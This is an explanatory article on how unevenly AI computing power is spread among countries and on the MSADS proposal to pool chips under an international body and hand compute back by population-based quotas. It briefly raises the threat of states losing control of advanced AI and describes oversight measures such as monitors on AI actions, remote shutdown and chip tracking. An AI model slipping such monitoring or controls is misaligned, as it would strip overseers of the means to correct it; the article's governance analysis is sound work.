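# Dynamic Compute Quotas: Dividing AI Computing Power Among Nations by Population and Need

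## How unevenly countries hold AI computing power

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it, and most of those chips are in the United States. The research group Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A dynamic compute quota, which would set each country's share by population and need and revise it over time, would have to start from this distribution.

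### Chips, training and inference

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and making or using one takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands. The most common kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a market that the American company Nvidia dominates. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Operators wire thousands of chips together into a cluster to share one job, and house the clusters in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and network connections. The world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, from January 2026.

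Training is the computation that creates a model. Chips process a huge amount of text, images or other data and adjust the model's numbers to improve its output. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites one example, the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for the full training of its V3 model of December 2024. That is equal to 2,000 chips running for about 58 days. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users, such as when a chatbot answers a question.

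Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, point out that the cost of inference rises with the number of users in a country, but the cost of training does not. A country of five million people that wants its own leading model therefore needs as much training compute as a country of five hundred million. They also project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the cluster used for it from $3 billion to about $21 billion.

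### Counting compute

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic calculation on two numbers with a decimal point. A training run is measured by the total number of operations it takes, and a chip's speed by the number it can perform per second.

Since chips differ widely in speed, a plain count of them misleads. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents, after the H100, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022. If a country has *n*ᵢ chips of type *i*, each with speed *s*ᵢ, then:

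H100-equivalents = Σ *n*ᵢ × (*s*ᵢ ÷ speed of one H100)

Epoch AI measures each chip's speed by the highest figure in its specifications for operations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, these came to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip.

The result is a theoretical rating. It can differ from the useful work done, partly because the formula leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried an index that includes them. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for capacity measured in 8-bit operations.

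Any world total goes out of date within months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The total was above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put it at around 20 million in May. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that some 60 giant sites totaled 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or about 27% of the compute then deployed, which implies 44 million worldwide. Two months of growth at the usual rate can't account for that increase. Some of the 60 sites were still under construction, which may explain part of the difference.

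### Host, owner and user

Suppose a hospital in Brazil rents AI capacity from Microsoft, and the chips are in a data centre in Ireland. That capacity could count towards the quota of the country where the chips are located (Ireland), where their owner is based (the United States) or where the capacity is used (Brazil).

The host country's courts and inspectors can reach the physical chips, while the owner's home country can reach the company. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that access to the chips leaves host states better placed than others to impose their rules on AI systems. The host and home countries are often different, both for data centres and elsewhere in the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov, in *AI supply chain country report* (2026), divided that chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries had a place in each. Swiss companies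 had links to nine elements, but only one involved work in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies had links to one, while four involved work in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link by itself establishes that a government has control.

Users of AI chips are the hardest to trace because many rent the chips, sometimes across borders. Epoch AI notes that most developers of the leading models rent the chips they use to train and run them. It also reports that current US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, with some restrictions. Counts of the chips inside China do not include that compute.

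### The split between countries

A commonly used estimate, published by Abecassis and colleagues in November 2025, puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Their source, an Epoch AI database of GPU clusters, sorts clusters by the country that hosts them, so it doesn't support their statement that the United States "controls" its 75%. Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, the United States contained about three-quarters of the computing performance in the database.

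The database also covered only 10–20% of the performance of the world's clusters in March 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The counts that Abecassis and colleagues took from it total about 1.4 million H100-equivalents (1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries together), at a time when the world total was nearing 15 million. Epoch AI still thought the overall distribution broadly representative, but it has since retired the dataset. The Chinese entries were the weakest part, and Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who used the same data, advised reading them as lower bounds.

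The October 2026 estimate instead uses customs records to track chips to their destinations from Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips go for packaging, a late step in their manufacture. Epoch AI added an estimate of the chips China makes for itself. This estimate also counts compute by host, and it gives the 72% and 10% above, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The American share has been rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a press report from Taipei on the study, puts it at 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. Shares also depend on the unit used. According to the same report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the compute, because its chips are slower models.

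The method changed between the two Chinese figures, 15% and then 10%, so the difference is not evidence of a decline. Smuggling also makes China's share harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. That puts China's total near 2 million, or about 13% of the world's at the time. All of this evidence is consistent with a share between 10% and 15%, but it is too uncertain to support a narrower range.

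The United States' share is similar when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That figure excludes other American owners, such as Elon Musk's xAI. Private firms hold most of the compute that a country is said to have, and governments own rather little. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the older database, companies' share of the compute in large AI clusters rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

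### Compute per person

The shares look even more uneven when compared with population, since the United States has 4% of the world's people. The figures in the table are illustrative. They come from applying the October 2026 shares to Josh You's total of 20 million H100-equivalents and dividing by round population figures. The EU's 5% share comes from the older database, so the EU row and the last row are rougher than the others.

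| | Share of compute | H100-equivalents | People | H100-equivalents per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 14.4 million | 340 million | 42 |
| European Union | 5% | 1.0 million | 450 million | 2.2 |
| China | 10% | 2.0 million | 1.4 billion | 1.4 |
| All other countries | 13% | 2.6 million | 6.0 billion | 0.4 |
| World | 100% | 20 million | 8.2 billion | 2.4 |

On these numbers, the United States has one H100-equivalent for every 24 people, about 30 times as much per person as China, which has one for every 700. The six billion people in the last group average one for every 2,300, but that group includes countries as different as Japan and Chad.

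Comparing countries within that group requires cruder measures. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 report on digital technology, sorts countries by income but has no count of AI chips for each income group, so it relies on stand-ins. One is the capacity of co-location data centres, where many firms rent space for their own servers. Another is who buys cloud computing from American providers, which comes closer to measuring who uses computing power.

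| Share of world total | High-income countries | Upper-middle-income | Lower-middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-location data centre capacity, June 2025 | 77% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Purchases of US cloud services, 2023 | 84% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

China and India account for much of what the middle columns show. The other middle-income countries have 48% of the world's people and 15% of its economic output, but 1% of the capacity of the 500 fastest listed supercomputers. According to World Bank figures, the United States has 200 times as many secure internet servers (the ordinary machines behind websites) per person as a typical middle-income country, and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries.

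These proxies probably understate how concentrated AI compute is. The American share grows as the measure gets closer to AI chips, from nearly 40% of co-location capacity to about half of supercomputer capacity and of secure servers, and 72% of AI compute.

The most detailed country-level picture comes from the study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues. In October 2023 they used the websites of six large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, to list every "cloud region", a group of linked data centres where customers can rent capacity. They also noted which of three Nvidia chips each region offered, the H100, the A100 (2020) or the V100 (2017). They found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. Almost half of those 101 were in China (27) and the United States (22).

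Countries also differed in how new their chips were. Eight cloud regions in the United States offered the H100, but only one did elsewhere, in the Netherlands. The United States, China and fifteen other countries had the A100. Another thirteen, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, had nothing newer than the V100. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips fit for training the "Compute North" and those with chips better suited to inference the "Compute South". Countries with no AI chips in the public cloud are the "Compute Desert", which includes most of the world's countries and every African country except South Africa.

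This census counted cloud regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen GPUs counted the same as one with tens of thousands. It also left out Google's TPUs and companies' own private clusters. The experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought better data would make the American lead look larger, since American regions probably had more chips of any given type. The data are also three years old. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none with GPUs, but *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) ranks several Gulf states among the world's largest single buyers of AI infrastructure.

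A country without chips can still use AI over the internet, so its people may be better off than a count of chips by host country implies. But in many low-income countries only about 5% of people use AI so far, compared with two-thirds or more in high-income countries, according to a United Nations Development Programme report that Ereli cites.

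## The proposal for dynamic compute quotas

Proposals to move computing power between countries are older than the idea of a quota. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examines how governments could influence who gets AI chips, and names redistribution between countries as one use of that influence. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the research organisation GovAI, suggests that governments or companies could create shared pools of compute, much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in low-income countries. Others have called for an International Compute Governance Consortium, which would begin by mapping who owns and controls high-end compute and then coordinate chip tracking. A quota system would also need that map, along with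 a rule for how much compute each country gets.

A dynamic quota would give a country a claim on compute that, unlike a subsidy, did not depend on a donor's willingness to pay. The idea appears in the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal to put most of the world's advanced AI chips under one international body. The proposal consists of a 16-page summary and a longer draft opened for comments, and the summary takes precedence where the two differ. Most of the summary is about keeping a race for advanced AI from ending in war, dictatorship or loss of control over the AI. Only two short passages discuss dynamic quotas. One presents them as a remedy for unfairness, and the other argues that states may come to see them as the only arrangement that works.

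### Deterrence by sabotage

MSADS builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start with cyberattacks, then disrupt the supply of chips, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centre and its power plant. The short paper *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence, or AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain) describes two motives for this sabotage. A state that rushes may lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it may keep control and become too powerful for other states to resist.

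In the more orderly version of MAIM, states watch each other's AI projects, keep their own facilities easy to disrupt, and perhaps share off-switches. They can then all advance at a similar, regulated pace.

MSADS says that MAIM alone cannot solve the problem of fairness, but doesn't explain why. The reason seems to be that countries growing at a similar pace from unequal starting points remain unequal. If MAIM worked perfectly and the United States and China both doubled their compute every year, the United States, which starts with about seven times as much as China, would still have about seven times as much ten years later. Indonesia, which has few advanced chips and little ability to sabotage anyone else's, would gain some safety from a stable standoff between the great powers but would not gain any compute.

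The author also objects that deterrence under MAIM wouldn't remove the pressure on states to automate, which explains why MSADS goes so much further. Even if two states had equally capable AI, each would still have an incentive to automate its industry, civil service and army faster than the other. In the author's view, this pressure would push people out of decisions and weaken democracies in particular, since a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work and taxes has less reason to treat them well. The author thinks a common institution could remove this pressure.

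### Pooling the chips and handing some back

That institution is the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). It is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six western European countries put their coal and steel industries under a shared executive, the High Authority, in the early 1950s. The IOCCR would likewise start with a strong executive that could act quickly. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. The author points out that the Community went from a public declaration to a signed treaty in only about eleven months, and that its institutions were working by the summer of 1952. However, the Community had only six members, and neither superpower was one of them.

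The IOCCR would then track production of the chips, confirm that shipments reached approved facilities, and concentrate compute for both training and inference in one or a very few monitored sites, starting with the largest existing training centres. The author considers this feasible because so few firms can make advanced chips. The sites would be far from cities and have remote shutdown mechanisms, so that member states could disable them, or in an extreme case bomb them, without killing many people. Nobody elsewhere could use more than a set amount of compute for AI research. The IOCCR would lower this limit as algorithms became more efficient.

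At these sites the IOCCR would develop AI models that it judged safe. It could use them only for narrow purposes, such as further safety work and defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Countries would use the models for approved purposes on the IOCCR's chips. Monitors would watch everything the AI did in the outside world, and members would share the knowledge behind any technology it invented. If the work looked dangerous, a large enough minority of states could vote to pause it, even if the IOCCR's leaders objected.

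Quotas would come in the last stage. As the situation stabilised, the IOCCR would shrink towards a monitoring role, and countries would regain control of a growing share of the compute. A dynamic quota system could divide that share by population and need, instead of entrenching the lead of whichever state was ahead.

Under MSADS, countries would get back mainly inference compute, for running the IOCCR's models on approved tasks. They would not regain the right to train rival models. Nigeria, for instance, might use its quota to run AI tutors and help plan its power grid, but not to develop a competitor to the IOCCR's best model.

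Countries would be running models on the IOCCR's chips from the first day, long before any were handed back. There would not be enough chips for everything every member wanted, so someone would have to divide them. MSADS has no rule for doing so during this period, even though the United States would already have given up the most and poorer countries would be looking for some sign that they would benefit.

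### Why the author thinks quotas would be needed

Near the end of the summary the author turns from what would be fair to what states would accept. The argument is only a few sentences long, and it can be laid out like this:

1. Once AI systems automate AI research, compute becomes the main thing that decides how capable a country's AI is.
2. States will then want comparable amounts of compute.
3. The United States has far more than any other country, so a direct deal for parity would be very hard to reach.
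4. The most populous countries will refuse any settlement that fixes them at less compute per person.
5. Therefore only an adjustable quota, run by a body like the IOCCR, can resolve the conflict.

The author hedges the conclusion by writing that states "may" come to recognise it. The premises are stated more firmly.

### Whether compute decides who leads

Compute is currently only one of several things that determine how good a country's AI is. By the author's figures, the compute used in training has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better training methods have added roughly another threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training run have added another threefold. Together, these improvements multiply what a fixed set of chips can do by about ten each year, which is more than the growth in compute contributes.

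An illustration shows what that means for a country with fewer chips. If hardware and methods together raise effective compute 45-fold a year (4.5 × 10), then a country with one-seventh of the leader's compute and equally good methods is behind by

ln 7 ÷ ln 45 ≈ 0.5 years

On these assumptions, China, with about a seventh of the American total, would be about six months behind and would stay that far behind as long as both countries grew at the same rate.

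Automation could break that last assumption. When AI systems do the research, a country's supply of researchers depends on how many copies its chips can run. The country with seven times the compute could run up to seven times as many AI researchers. It would find better methods sooner, and those would make each of its chips more productive, so the gap would widen instead of holding at six months. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 plan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, describes an American advantage in compute "which will compound the lead", in a passage quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. How fast it would compound is unclear, since seven times as many researchers rarely make seven times as many discoveries, and there is no obvious reason why AI researchers would be different.

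The best evidence on whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team had access to internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures for training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

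The estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Even so, Cotra (2026) thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. Cotra, who wrote *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works at METR but took no part in the study. The policy requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with automation rather than extra compute as a plausible cause. A few days later Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

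This is good evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence that compute now decides who leads. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which appears to count against the premise. But automated AI researchers run on inference chips, so inference compute may explain Anthropic's extra speed. Settling this would require knowing whether automated research is limited by chips, good ideas, data or human supervision. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

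The redactions are a small piece of evidence that compute alone does not decide who is ahead. Anthropic told METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such a document would contain little worth hiding if only compute mattered, so Anthropic evidently believes that know-how still matters, at least for now.

The premise fits better in a world where everyone runs the same models, because no one has better methods and the number of chips is the main difference left. The IOCCR would create that world. But it would also keep frontier research to itself, so a country with a large quota could use it to get more work done, but not to build better models and pull further ahead. The extra work would still matter a great deal for its economy, but the danger of a compounding lead, which makes the argument urgent, would arise mostly without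 the IOCCR.

### Who would want parity, and who could insist on it

The premise that states will want comparable amounts of compute is plausible for perhaps a handful of them. The United States and China would each probably want at least as much as the other, but this is harder to believe of Denmark or Uruguay. Most countries never tried to match the nuclear powers and relied on alliances or treaties instead, though nuclear weapons are an imperfect analogy. A small country might be content with guaranteed access to good models and some protection against other countries' misuse of theirs. The few states that do want comparable amounts would have to be part of any settlement for it to work.

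The American lead is the best supported of the four premises. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, and its share is rising. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. It also calls the lead fragile because of limits on the American power grid, slow permits and local opposition, while China and the Gulf states are trying to catch up. If the lead shrank before negotiations began, a direct deal between the two largest powers would become easier and the case for a quota would weaken.

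The claim about populous countries is the least certain. They already have far less compute per person than the United States and have not refused to deal with it for that reason. The author presumably means that living with an inequality differs from signing a treaty that makes it permanent. The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, again only an analogy, offers evidence for and against the claim. India has never signed the treaty and objects that it divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, but Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil all joined on unequal terms.

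A more direct test came in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critique by the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the caps would seriously harm countries whose AI plans depended on getting more compute, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It predicted that the caps would encourage an alternative supply of AI technology, led by China.

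That supports part of the premise, since countries do resent a ceiling that someone else sets and will look for another supplier if they can find one. But Singapore and the Emirates are small and rich, and their grievance was about room to grow, not compute per person. A quota based on population would give them less room than almost any other rule.

A country also needs leverage for its refusal to matter. China makes its own chips and has nuclear weapons, so no settlement could last long without China's agreement. Nigeria has more than 200 million people but no comparable way to block an agreement, and the other states might go ahead without it.

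### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if every premise were true, they would be hard to combine. The second premise is about compute per country and the fourth is about compute per person, and two countries with different populations cannot be equal on both measures. The table illustrates this with the United States and China, using the same world pool of 20 million H100-equivalents and the same population figures as the earlier table of compute per person.

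| | United States | China | Per 1,000 Americans | Per 1,000 Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present shares | 14.4 million | 2.0 million | 42 | 1.4 |
| Equal national totals (the two countries' present compute, split evenly) | 8.2 million | 8.2 million | 24 | 5.9 |
| Equal amounts per person worldwide | 0.8 million | 3.4 million | 2.4 | 2.4 |

If the United States and China had equal totals, the United States would have four times as much compute per person. According to the fourth premise, China will reject this. Equal amounts per person would give China four times as much compute in total. If compute decides power, as the first premise holds, the United States would find that at least as alarming as China finds the present situation. A quota set by population would therefore leave the contest for parity in place and mostly change which country was behind.

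One solution, which MSADS comes close to, is to keep the compute for frontier research with the IOCCR, where no country could turn it against another, and divide only civilian compute by quota. Parity between states would then matter less, and population would be a reasonable basis for the quotas. But countries could put civilian compute to military use because, as the author notes when criticising MAIM, AI systems can switch to military tasks without the long retraining that human workers need. The arrangement therefore depends on how well the IOCCR can see what each country does with its quota.

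The claim that *only* a quota could work is also too strong, because other plans try to make AI safe between rival states without dividing compute by population. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. If nobody could train a more powerful model, a large stock of chips would be less of a threat to others, though still an economic advantage.

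Under Plan A, the United States and China would instead declare their compute, pause the training of new models, and later resume it with their research open to each other. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy its own chips before the other could take them. This is meant to keep the peace by making both sides vulnerable, even if they have unequal amounts of compute. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would ration growth under the plan by auctioning permits for scarce automation capacity, and would use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend. An auction favours whoever can pay, so it would do little for a poor country unless some of the money was shared across borders.

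None of these plans centres on a national share that rises and falls by rule, and MSADS seems to be the only proposal that does. But the premises don't show why the quota should be *dynamic*. A treaty that gave every country a fixed amount per person would meet the populous countries' objection just as well, with only occasional updates from the census. The case for adjustment has to rest on two other points, which the author doesn't make: needs change, and no leading state would plausibly go from 72% of the world's compute to 4% in one step.

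A weaker conclusion is justified. If states ever pool most of their advanced chips, they will need a rule for dividing access to them, and populous countries with little compute will argue for one that takes population into account. Whether they get it depends on bargaining, including what would persuade the United States to join.

### What the proposal leaves open

MSADS contains no formula. It says that access should better reflect population and need, but not how much weight each should have or whether present holdings should count. The decision about present holdings could matter more than all the others. A rule that weighted population and present holdings equally would leave the United States with about 38% of the pool, compared with 4% under population alone.

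"Need" has no definition either, and the obvious ones conflict. A poor country with few doctors and teachers might need AI more than a rich one does. But a rich country with a highly digital economy could use more AI straight away, and would call that need too. An ageing country could cite its shortage of workers, and a country under threat of invasion could cite its defence.

The proposal doesn't explain whether "dynamic" means that shares would change every year, every decade or only when members voted to change them. The interval matters because the pool of computing power is growing by about 3.3-fold a year. If shares changed every five years, the pool would grow almost 400-fold between changes at that rate, and a country whose needs changed in the first year would wait through most of that growth for a new share.

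The proposal also doesn't specify who would decide the quotas. MSADS has voting rules for other matters. Light penalties need fewer votes than severe ones, and roughly 30% of members, as an illustration, could switch off a dangerous project. It's not obvious which of these rules, if any, would suit quotas. If all 193 members of the United Nations joined and each had one vote, 30% would be 58 countries, and the 58 smallest together have less than 1% of the world's people. That may be acceptable for stopping a dangerous project. For dividing the world's compute, India would want votes weighted by population, and the United States would probably want them weighted by what each member had contributed.

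*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for a similar omission, objecting that the plan has a lot of detail on making compute visible and on each side's power to destroy the other's, but almost none on how the two governments would decide what the compute may be used for. MSADS has more provisions for making decisions, but most of them are for stopping dangerous projects. It includes a principle for sharing out the compute but no procedure for applying it.

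## What a quota would divide and how it would be measured

A formula that gave Kenya 0.7% of the world's compute would also have to define compute. It could mean chips in Kenyan data centres, time on chips elsewhere, a number of calculations, or a number of chatbot answers. Each definition would put Kenya in a different position, and each has its own problems.

### Four things a quota could count

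The simplest quota would count the chips installed in a country. The country, or companies inside it, would hold the hardware, and inspectors would add it up in H100-equivalents. But a count of chips doesn't show who uses them. Malaysia has one very large AI data centre, DayOne Nusajaya, which Epoch AI put at about 490,000 H100-equivalents for October 2026. If a pool of 10 million H100-equivalents were split equally among the world's people, Malaysia's 35 million people would be entitled to about 43,000. That site alone would hold more than ten times Malaysia's quota, and all of it would count against Malaysia even if foreign companies rented every chip.

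Someone also has to buy the chips. If a country can't afford them, a quota of installed chips only gives it permission to own them. The largest AI data centre by compute is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, whose chips belong to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its computing power at 1.112 million H100-equivalents and its cost at $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent.

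A quota could instead count chip-hours in shared facilities. One H100-equivalent running for one hour is one unit, so a quota of 1,000 H100-equivalents comes to 8.76 million units a year. The operator of the facility (under MSADS, the IOCCR) would hold the hardware and log the time each country used. Computing time can't be stored, so a yearly total doesn't guarantee that a country gets hours when it needs them. If Kenyan schools need AI tutors on weekday mornings, chip-hours at three on a Sunday morning are of little use to them. Chips also stand idle or go down for maintenance, which is why, according to Epoch AI, large AI data centres typically draw only 60–80% of their power capacity on average. The rules would have to specify whether a country gets a share of the installed capacity or of the hours delivered.

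If the quota measured operations performed, only the arithmetic a country did would count against its quota, whoever held the chips. This would require a trustworthy meter on every chip, or records good enough to reconstruct the total. Operations are a sensible unit for training, because the total in a run is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, but a poor one for inference. A chip running a chatbot spends much of its time moving the model's numbers in and out of memory, so it can be fully occupied while doing a small fraction of the arithmetic it could do.

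The last option is to measure the use of a finished model, in completed tasks or in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The provider would hold both the hardware and the model, and Kenya would have something like a prepaid account. This is the easiest arrangement for a country with few engineers and an unreliable power grid, but it lets the provider decide which model to run and which requests to refuse. A provider that was short of chips could supply every token in Kenya's quota but move Kenyan users to a weaker model without telling them.

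Chip-hours fit MSADS best, because its members would run the IOCCR's models on the IOCCR's inference chips. The H100-equivalent is a flawed unit because it rates chips by 8-bit arithmetic alone. The average H100-equivalent became about 1.8 times as useful for agentic inference in one year, based on the figures in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). Two countries with equal quotas could therefore receive quite different amounts of useful work if one had newer chips. An index that also covers memory, such as Epoch AI's, would be fairer, but someone would have to revise it as models changed, and every revision would raise some countries' quotas and lower others'.

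### Why training divides badly

Inference is easy to divide because an operator can run many copies of a finished model, each working independently on its own group of chips. A country with half as many chips can therefore serve about half as many people with answers of the same quality.

In training, all the chips work on a single set of numbers and must keep exchanging results. With half the compute, a developer gets a less capable model or takes twice as long to train the same one. If every country trained a model with its own share, the world could use enough compute for one excellent model and get almost two hundred worse ones.

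The table illustrates how much countries' quotas would differ if a pool of 10 million H100-equivalents were divided equally among 8.2 billion people. It uses round population figures and compares each quota with Colossus 2. The last column assumes that a company trains a model for three months on all of Colossus 2, and that the work could be split perfectly over any number of chips.

| | Population | Quota (H100-equivalents) | Quota as a share of Colossus 2 | Time to repeat the training run |
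|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 1,780,000 | 160% | under 2 months |
| Kenya | 57 million | 69,500 | 6% | 4 years |
| Luxembourg | 680,000 | 830 | 0.07% | over 300 years |

India could train a leading model if it gave up most other uses of its quota for a while. Kenya would finish four years late, and its model would be long out of date. The comparison somewhat understates Kenya's position, because three companies (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor) share Colossus 2, and Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one site whether or not a network joins them. Even if the largest real training cluster were only a third of the site, Kenya's quota would be less than a fifth of that cluster.

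The largest sites are also growing quickly. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1.824 million H100-equivalents in early 2027, slightly more than India's quota in this example. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, about as fast as the world's total compute has grown. India's quota would keep pace with the largest site only if the pool being divided grew at that rate too.

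These quotas would provide substantial computing power for inference. Kenya's would be nearly as large as Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Kenya's quota would also be enough to train older models. If we count DeepSeek's chips as roughly equal to H100s, Kenya could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 40 hours and Luxembourg in 140 days.

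Countries could also combine their quotas. Africa has about 1.5 billion people, so its governments together would have slightly more compute than India. They would have to agree on what to train, which languages and uses to favour, and who would control the model. They would not face these decisions under MSADS, because only the IOCCR could train frontier models.

Small quotas would not enforce that restriction on their own, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows. MIRI favours halting the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but neither for smaller runs. The upper limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be. It would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning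 model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Luxembourg's 830 H100-equivalents, at their full rated speed, would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week. Real training reaches only a fraction of that speed, so a month or two is more realistic, but the quota of one of the world's smallest rich countries would still be enough to break the limit. A quota small enough to prevent any forbidden training would be too small to be worth having. The MIRI draft therefore relies on monitoring what chips do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the draft's threshold for monitoring hardware as 16 H100s, about a fiftieth of Luxembourg's quota.

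### What a fixed quota buys as AI improves

The same chips do more useful work each year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI in September, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

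A country with a fixed quota would not get all of that gain, because the estimate is in dollars and the quota is in hardware. Some of the fall in the price of AI comes from cheaper chips. Roodman and Bye describe the price of AI as falling six times faster than the price of compute. If that refers to rates on a logarithmic scale, compute became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of roughly 8.5 for everything else. They also suggest that companies charge a premium when they first reach a new level of performance and lose it as competitors arrive, but the loss of that premium doesn't increase what a country can do with chips it already has.

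*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a smaller fall in price, 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about threefold to better algorithms. Threefold is a reasonable, cautious estimate of the yearly gain in what a quota measured in H100-equivalents can do. Faster chips don't add to this gain, because a chip that is 2.5 times as fast uses 2.5 times as much of the quota. If *Q* is the quota and *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency, then after *t* years the quota can do as much as *Q* × *g*ᵗ could at the start.

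Suppose Kenya's quota can run AI tutors of a certain quality for one million pupils. With a threefold yearly gain, the same quota could serve 27 million after three years, about half the country's population. With a 13-fold yearly gain, it could serve 2.2 billion. Planners would need to know which rate was closer to the truth, and the 13-fold estimate is itself an average over models of different ages. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

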